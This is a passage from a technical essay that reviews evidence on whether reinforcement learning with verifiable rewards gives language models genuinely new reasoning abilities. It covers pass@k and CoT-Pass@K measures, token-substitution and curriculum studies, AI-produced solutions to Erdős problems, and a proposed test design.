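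On a planning task called boxnet, ProRL was still ahead after 16,384 attempts, having solved 49% of the problems to the base model's 35%. But on a task about evaluating mathematical functions, the base model reached 100% after 32 attempts, while ProRL remained at 90%.

If a model never solves a problem in 8,192 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as one in 2,700, at 95% confidence. More attempts lower this bound but never bring it to zero.

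The number of attempts made during training is a more sensible standard than an arbitrary threshold. Suppose the base model finds a solution once in 10,000 attempts, and training returns to the problem 100 times with eight attempts each. The solution then has only about an 8% chance of ever appearing and earning a reward. If the trained model nevertheless finds it reliably, it probably carried over something it learned from other problems. Yet the base model would probably find the solution too in a test with 8,192 attempts, so the solution would count as old.

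Answer formats can also create false gains. Wu and colleagues found that base models often gave the right answer in a form that the checker rejected, such as "561 = 3 × 11 × 17" when it expected only the part after the equals sign, so they rewrote the instructions and loosened the checks. Without such corrections, a model that had only learned to follow the format would appear to have learned to factorise.

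### Lucky guesses

The main objection to pass@k is that it counts correct answers reached by bad reasoning. Answers to AIME problems are integers from 0 to 999. A program that guessed one at random each time would be right with probability 1/1,000, and its chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts would be

1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴ ≈ 64%.

That is more than the trained model's 60% in the opening example, so even a program with no mathematical ability would eventually overtake it. A language model can guess much better. If it can narrow an answer down to 100 equally likely numbers, 128 guesses give it a 72% chance of including the right one. Training that makes a model more consistent also reduces the variety of its guesses, which lowers its pass@k even if its reasoning is no worse.

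Yue and colleagues anticipated the problem. They point out that a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by luck, yet the curves also crossed for code. They also removed the AIME problems that the base model sometimes got right without any reasoning, and found a similar trend in the remaining 18 of 30.

They then read the solutions to the hardest remaining problems, those with a success rate below 5%. The base model had answered seven. Leaving out one unclear case, it had at least one sound solution for five of the other six. The trained model had answered six and had a sound solution for four. On GSM8K, which is much easier, the base model had a sound solution for 24 of 25 problems and the trained model for 23 of 25.

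Whether a solution counts as sound can depend on how strict the reader is. Yue and colleagues print two of the base model's AIME solutions as examples of correct reasoning. In one, the model must find how many residents of a town own all four of certain items. It uses a valid formula but writes 1,924 for a sum that comes to 2,024, and 805 for one that comes to 905. The errors cancel when it subtracts one sum from the other, and it gets the right answer, 73. A strict reader would reject this solution even though its method is valid.

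### Requiring correct reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter measure called CoT-Pass@K in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. It counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, are correct.

The difference can be large. If a base model gives the right answer 1% of the time, but with sound reasoning in only a tenth of those cases, its pass@256 is 92% and its CoT-Pass@256 is 23%.

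Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, its RLVR version, on five maths tests. The models produced too much reasoning for people to check, so the researchers used a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, as the judge. It checked each solution several times, and they calculated results for accepting a solution if any check passed, if most did, or if all did. They also read some of the hardest cases themselves.

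By the ordinary measure, which checks only the final answer, the base model caught up with the trained model, as Yue and colleagues had found. When the reasoning had to be correct too, the trained model kept a clear lead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. The AIME 2025 result is more convincing because the competition took place after the base model's training data ended, so the model couldn't have memorised the solutions.

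On the other three tests, the stricter measure made less difference. The base model could already solve most of MATH-500 and AMC23 with sound reasoning in a few attempts, which left little room for improvement. On Minerva, the trained model did no better than the base model. Wen and colleagues suggest this is because Minerva has many physics problems and free-form answers, while the training used maths problems with integer answers.

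The judge could have accepted bad reasoning or rejected sound but untidy reasoning. Accepting bad reasoning would help the base model catch up, since each extra attempt is another chance for bad reasoning to pass, and that makes the remaining gap more impressive. Rejecting untidy reasoning would create a false gap if the base model's solutions are harder to follow. A better test would apply the same measure to more models, with human readers who don't know which model wrote which solution.

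Wu and colleagues accept the general concern in their revised paper. They note that many of their tests check only the final answer, and that with thousands of attempts even rare checker mistakes can change which problems count as solved. Their counts therefore can't refute the AIME result.

Wen and colleagues also offer a theory of why training improves a model's reasoning even when it rewards only the answers. GRPO compares the reward for each attempt with the average for a group of attempts at the same problem, and makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and 20% of a model's attempts use sound reasoning. If sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and flawed reasoning 10% of the time, the average reward is 0.26. Sound attempts score 0.64 above that on average and flawed ones 0.16 below, so training favours sound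 reasoning.

This depends on sound reasoning being more likely than flawed reasoning to give the right answer. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that a model may tend to reach correct answers through bad reasoning, and that training would then strengthen this tendency. In their reproduction of DAPO, the model eventually answered most of the easier training problems correctly almost every time, but a substantial share of its solutions still contained flawed reasoning.

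The theory is also compatible with the view that RLVR makes old solutions more likely. It explains how sound reasoning becomes more common once the model produces some, but not how a model could start producing a kind of reasoning it has never used. However, CoT-Pass@K does undermine the evidence that base models already had sound solutions to nearly every problem their trained versions could solve.

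### Changing a few tokens

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) changed how a base model writes its answers and measured how much of the benefit of training each change reproduced, instead of counting successes. They used Qwen3-4B-Base and a version they had trained with GRPO. On the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, training raised accuracy on one attempt from 10.0% to 19.3%.

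They first sharpened the base model without training it. Their method, power sampling, raises the probability of each whole answer to the fourth power and rescales the results, which favours answers that were already likely. Two answers with probabilities of 60% and 40% would end up at 84% and 16%. On the easier MATH-500, this raised accuracy from 71% to 73%, compared with 84% for the trained model. On AIME it brought no consistent improvement, and more answers ended in repetition or without a result.

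This result counts against the simplest version of the sharpening explanation, in which the base model already gives its highest probabilities to the right answers and the only difficulty is finding them. The test used one sampling method with one length limit, so a better search might find more right answers.

In the next experiment, the base model wrote the answer except where its top choice for the next token differed from the trained model's. In those cases, the researchers used the trained model's top choice. These substitutions made up only about 4% of tokens, but they raised accuracy to 18.4%, achieving about 90% of the gain from training.

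| Change to the base model | Accuracy on one attempt |
|---|---|
| None | 10.0% |
| Insert "Wait" by a fixed rule | 4.5% |
| Start with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Start with "Alright", and use the base model's own top choice at each disagreement | 14.7% |
| Use the trained model's choice at each disagreement | 18.4% |
| Trained model, for comparison | 19.3% |

The trained model nearly always begins with "Alright". Forcing the base model to begin the same way recovered 35% of the gain, though the word has no mathematical content. The word presumably prompts a style of working that the base model had already learned from its training data. This part of the gain is good evidence that training draws out existing ability.

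The rest was harder to imitate. The trained model often writes "Wait" before checking its work, but inserting the word by rule made the base model much worse, probably because it interrupted reasoning that was going well. Among successful answers to problems that the base model had failed 16 times, about three quarters of the replaced tokens were ordinary changes of wording, and few were words like "Wait". Success depended on making the right choice at the right point, and none of the fixed rules captured that.

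The replacements were few, but they changed the whole answer because the base model continued from each one. Its answers grew from about 3,200 tokens to 6,200, nearly as long as the trained model's.

Zhang and colleagues then repeated the pass@k comparison. At k = 256, the base model solved 61.6% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%, so by this test training had added nothing. The combination of the two solved 67.5%. Choosing one model at random for each whole answer, in proportions that matched the combination's accuracy on one attempt, solved only 61.5%. The trained model's choices therefore helped more than its own pass@k results suggested, and the combination kept much of the base model's variety.

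The combination's lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.3 to 10.7 points. The combination also runs both models at every token, so it uses more computation for the same number of attempts. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that training created solutions the base model could never have produced.

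Their result does show why that claim is so hard to test. Suppose a solution depends on 20 choices, and the base model makes each one correctly half the time. It would get all 20 right only about once in a million attempts. Even 1,024 attempts would almost certainly miss the solution, although the model often gets each individual choice right.

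## Abilities the base model lacked: the evidence and what would count as proof

Training can enable a model to regularly solve a problem it almost never solved before, without teaching it any new step. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It gets all ten right in 0.1% of attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 90%, it succeeds in 35% of attempts, more than 350 times as often. For the earlier solution that depended on twenty choices, the same change raises the success rate from one in a million to about one in eight.

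This is a good argument that self-training can produce abilities the base model didn't have in any usable sense. Few people would call a model able to solve a problem if it needed a million attempts, even if it could already do each step.

### Training on steps, testing on chains

In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the idea by training models on single steps and then giving them chains of two to five steps. They invented four algebra systems so that the models couldn't have seen the problems before. In one system, each item is three letters, and combining two items adds their letters' positions in the alphabet, counting A as 0 and starting again after Z. For example, A, C, Z combined with B, B, C gives B, D, B. The training set had 3,200 single combinations from each system, and the test had 800 longer problems.

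A problem counted as out of reach if the base model failed all 128 attempts, and as solvable if the trained model succeeded at least one time in eight. Training with GRPO moved 22.6% of the out-of-reach problems into the solvable group, where the average success rate was about 60%. The success rate on whole chains correlated with the product of the success rates on the separate steps, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96.

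Training never rewarded a model for a chain, so it can't have worked by finding rare correct chains and making them more common. The models improved on chains because they had trained on the steps.

Whether the ability counts as new is harder to say, because 128 failed attempts are little proof that the base model lacked it. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a model gets each of five steps right 30% of the time, so it solves the whole problem in 0.24% of attempts. They class this as out of reach, but the model has a 27% chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 attempts, and a 92% chance in 1,024. Under the larger pass@k tests, the ability would usually count as one the model already had.

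The distinction matters less for longer chains. If the base model had a 30% chance of getting each of twenty steps right, it would complete the chain about once in 29 billion attempts. If training raised that chance to 70%, the model would succeed about once in 1,250. Wang and colleagues accept that the training may add no knowledge, but they call the reliable combination of known steps a new capability. That seems right for long chains, where no realistic number of attempts could replace the training.

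But an overseer could get much of the same gain from the untrained model. If the model's wrong answers to a step vary widely, a vote among 25 answers will usually pick the right one even when only 30% of them are correct. Five steps would then take 125 short calls. The team would have the ability before any training, and distillation would make it available in one call.

Some of the gain may also come from learning the answer format, because Wang and colleagues required the answer in the model's final box to match the correct answer exactly.

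After training, the Llama and Gemma models improved most on steps they had been bad at but got worse at some they had mastered, while the Qwen models lost little. Training for the highest average reward allows such losses. If 90 skills rise from 30% to 70% and ten fall from 95% to 60%, the average success rate still rises from 36.5% to 69%.

### Problems at the edge of a model's ability

Sharpening the steps requires the model to succeed at them sometimes, because the model learns nothing under GRPO from a group of attempts that all fail. A useful group has at least one success and one failure. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, about 8% of its groups of eight attempts will be useful. At a 0.1% success rate, fewer than 1% will be.

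One response is to train for longer, so that rare successes have more chances to appear. The developers of ProRL reported in 2025 that prolonged reinforcement learning expands the range of problems a model can solve, but Wu and colleagues later found that the ProRL model had lost the ability to solve far more problems than it had gained. They also found that some trained models became less certain about individual tokens while their final answers became more alike, so more varied wording doesn't show that a model is exploring more solutions.

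Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, chose the training problems more carefully and gave the model some help. Each of their three rounds had three steps:

1. The model tried each training problem 256 times, which showed which problems it solved easily, rarely or never.
2. An outside teacher model wrote worked solutions to between 20 and 43 problems near the edge of the model's ability, and the model trained on them.
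3. The model trained with GRPO on a range of problems that included hard ones but still gave it enough successes to learn from.

They applied this to five models and tested them on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500. On average, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by half a point. For each model, the table counts problems out of 560. The losses are calculated from the totals Cai and colleagues give before and after training.

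| Model | Unsolved before training | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 86 | 53 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50 | 15 | 4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 71 | 29 | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 170 | 90 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 161 | 39 | 6 |

The models gained 226 problems and lost 38, whereas every model that Wu and colleagues studied lost more than it gained. Luck alone is unlikely to explain such a lopsided result.

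But this isn't pure self-training, because the teacher wrote between 60 and 103 solutions for each model over the three rounds. Its instructions told it to check its work halfway through and consider another method. So few examples can't contain much mathematics, but they could teach a way of working that helps with many problems. Cai and colleagues didn't report results for the teacher's solutions alone or for the curriculum without them, so the comparison with ordinary RLVR can't separate their effects.

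Some of the starting scores also look wrong. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B is a reasoning model that Wen and colleagues trusted to judge other models' solutions, yet here it solved none of the AIME 2024 problems on its first attempt and 15% of MATH500. A length limit that cut off its answers could have caused this, and training could then have raised its score by shortening them. The one-attempt figures also need caution because two tables in the paper give Qwen2.5-7B different MATH500 scores after the curriculum, 64% and 46%.

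The results are good evidence that careful training can avoid the losses seen in ordinary RLVR. They are weaker evidence that a model can extend its own abilities, because a teacher provided the extra help at the edge of those abilities.

### When easy-to-hard training should keep working

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, study when a model can keep improving without a teacher. In each round, the model answers n questions, an outside verifier discards the wrong answers, and the model trains on the rest. A better model gets more answers accepted, which gives it more to learn from in the next round.

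They prove a minimum for the accuracy after each round. Leaving out a small correction for luck in sampling, if the model now answers a share x of the questions correctly, its next accuracy will, with high probability, be at least

1 − γ − b/√x.

Here γ is a small share of questions on which the model does much worse than its average, and b shrinks as the number of questions grows. Suppose γ is 0.05 and b is 0.2. A model that starts at 10% has a guaranteed accuracy of 32% after one round, then 60%, 69% and 71%, where it levels off. A model that starts at 4% has no guarantee, because the formula gives a negative number. Four times as many questions would halve b, and the guaranteed accuracy would then rise from any starting point between about 1% and 84%.

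The theory therefore predicts continued gains under certain conditions:

- The questions are neither too hard nor too easy for the starting model.
- Each round has enough questions.
- With an easy-to-hard curriculum, each level is moderately harder than the last. If the levels are too similar, the order makes little difference, and if they are too far apart, success at one level doesn't prepare the model for the next.

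The growing puzzles in the 2018 experiment by Christiano and colleagues followed a similar schedule.

Liu and colleagues prove an upper limit only on the performance they can guarantee. A model could do better than that guaranteed minimum, so the proof doesn't establish their claim that this kind of self-improvement has an inherent upper limit. The proofs also assume that the model has some chance of answering each question correctly and that training keeps it close to where it started, so they can't show how a model could gain an ability it had no chance of using before.

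The experiments mostly fit the predictions. On GSM8K, Qwen3-32B rose from 39% to 44% in three rounds, while Llama-3.2-3B started at 6% and stayed there. On easier problems from the DeepMind Mathematics collection, Llama-3.2-3B rose from 37% to 54%, but Qwen3-32B fell from 98% to 97%. The number of questions per round also mattered. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B fell from 28% to 23% with 600 questions but rose to 31% with 2,400.

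These GSM8K scores are strangely low, since Sun and colleagues measured 73% for the much smaller Phi-4-mini before training. The setup may have held the models back, so part of the gain could come from overcoming that handicap. Liu and colleagues also measured accuracy on a single attempt, which can't show whether the solutions were new.

The experiments compared the curriculum with training on an even mix of easy, medium and hard problems in every round, and with schedules in between. For nine of ten kinds of problems, the best schedule moved towards harder problems but kept some of each level throughout. On sums with several additions and subtractions, the best schedule beat the even mix by 17 percentage points, and complete separation of the levels beat the even mix by 11. On finding the nearest whole-number root, complete separation was nearly seven points worse than the even mix.

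### Problems that nobody had solved

New mathematics is a different kind of evidence, because no overseer can pass on an answer that nobody knows, but someone has to check that the answer was unknown. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had found the solutions in existing papers that Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing Erdős's problems, didn't know about.

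Bloom later helped Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, build a more careful test. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) argue that individual successes cannot replace a test that gives every model the same problems and budget. Bloom picked 68 difficult and interesting problems from the 652 still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. It has no internet access and can spend up to $300 and 72 hours on each problem.

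In Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models tested solved none. Astra solved three more with larger budgets and repeated attempts, though all the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the main test. It solved one problem in all six attempts and another in all four, so those two successes weren't flukes. It solved two others only once in three attempts.

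The test may underestimate the models, because writing a proof in Lean can be much harder than finding it. An OpenAI model's earlier disproof of another Erdős conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

Other people and systems have since solved more of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that a total of 17 had been solved by 29 October 2026, many of them in a large release by OpenAI. Epoch AI notes that none of the models it had tested by then had training data from after June, so they couldn't have learned any of these solutions.

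On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. They covered 372 groups of results, as International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The model's success rate can't be calculated from these figures, because one group can cover several problems and OpenAI left out results it considered minor.

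OpenAI withdrew only three of its 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that a sign error in one paper had affected two others, and that OpenAI also revised 14 more. A company representative said that OpenAI had published about half the results without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Nobody yet knows how many errors remain.

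### What the new mathematics shows about overseers

A month earlier, OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. It is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* describes a team of about 10,000 agents that exchanged 2.7 million messages. Another model then spent 17 hours writing the proof in Lean.

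Mathematicians interviewed in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believe the 166-page proof is correct but have learned little from it. They also say people were getting close to a solution. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge later found that the Lean proof doesn't match the written one. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen still thinks the Lean version solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

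Results like these show that a system can find answers its overseers didn't have. They count against the objection that training with an overseer of ordinary intelligence can't produce superhuman systems, at least where a program can check the work. They support the reassurance less, because the overseers can trust that the Lean proof establishes its formal statement but can't yet follow the argument, and it took outside experts to notice that the two versions differ.

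The results give little evidence about how much self-training contributed. OpenAI hasn't named the model that wrote the 722 manuscripts or published its prompts, so outsiders can't tell how much of its ability came from pretraining, from reinforcement learning, or from the computation it used on each problem. In Epoch AI's comparison, Astra outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on the same budget, but the two models may differ in many ways besides self-training, and Epoch AI didn't test either one's base model.

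The Navier–Stokes result came from ten thousand agents working together, which is an example of amplification. The announcement doesn't show that any single model could do the same after distillation, so a success could be more informative about amplification than about training.

Older models may also be able to do more than anyone has asked of them. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results on long-standing problems. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Ryan Fedasiuk as observing that GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable later proved one of the results in their ordinary chat interfaces. Knowing which problem to try is a useful hint, and the chat versions may have been able to look up the new proof. But the example shows how easily people could mistake a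 better choice of questions for a new ability.

### A test that could settle the question

A convincing test would compare a model before and after self-training, under six conditions:

1. **Equal total computation.** The base model should get the computation that went into training as well as the same number of attempts. It should be free to spend this on voting or searching, and both models should use the same checker to choose their answers.
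2. **New problems.** Someone should write the problems after both models' training data ends, so that neither model can have memorised the solutions.
3. **Checked reasoning.** A solution should count only if the reasoning is sound. The people or programs checking it shouldn't know which model wrote it.
4. **A version without the outside signal.** One copy of the model should train on true answers or an independent checker's verdicts, and another only on its own judgments.
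5. **Untrained tasks.** The test should include kinds of problems that the training left out. Success on these would be hard to explain as making familiar solutions more common.
6. **The overseer's own score.** The overseer should try the same problems, both alone and with the help of copies of the model.

The first condition can change a result considerably. In the algebra experiment by Wang and colleagues, training took 100 steps, apparently with 128 problems per step and eight attempts at each, for a total of about 102,400 attempts. Dividing these among the 800 test problems would give the base model 128 more attempts at each. That would double its attempts, without counting the compute used to update the network. However, a trained model can be used on millions of later problems, which reduces the training compute per problem, so researchers should report the comparison with and without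 training compute.

If the trained model beats the base model under the first three conditions, it has gained an ability that the base model lacked in practice. If the copy trained on its own judgments does equally well, the outside signal wasn't necessary. If the trained model beats the overseer working alone, the overseer's own ability isn't a ceiling on the model's. The score of the overseer's team matters because the reassurance requires the team to stay ahead of the model.

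None of the main studies meets the first condition. The table shows how they do on the other five.

| Study | New problems | Checked reasoning | Version without outside signal | Untrained tasks | Overseer's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra steps and chains | Yes | No | No | Longer chains only | No |
| Curriculum with a teacher | AIME 2025, for some models | No | No | No | No |
| Easy-to-hard training | Generated graph problems only | No | No | No | No |
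| CoT-Pass@K, by Wen and colleagues | AIME 2025 | Yes, by a model | No | Minerva, with no gain | No |
| Knights and Knaves, by Qi and colleagues | Unclear | No | Yes | Larger puzzles and MATH | Yes, as a judge |
| Weak-to-strong training, by Burns and colleagues | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| FrontierMath Erdős | Yes | Yes, by Lean | No | Unknown | Nobody had solved any |

FrontierMath Erdős does well on several conditions but doesn't compare a model before and after training. Qi and colleagues come closest to showing what the outside signal contributes, though the gains they measured may largely come from sharpening.

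The full test would be inexpensive to run on the algebra systems, because a program can generate new problems and check every step of the reasoning as well as the answer. Researchers could add a model trained only on its own majority answers, a base model that votes on each step, and an overseer that often gets single steps wrong. They could also extend the chains from five steps to twenty, so that extra attempts alone would hardly help the base model.
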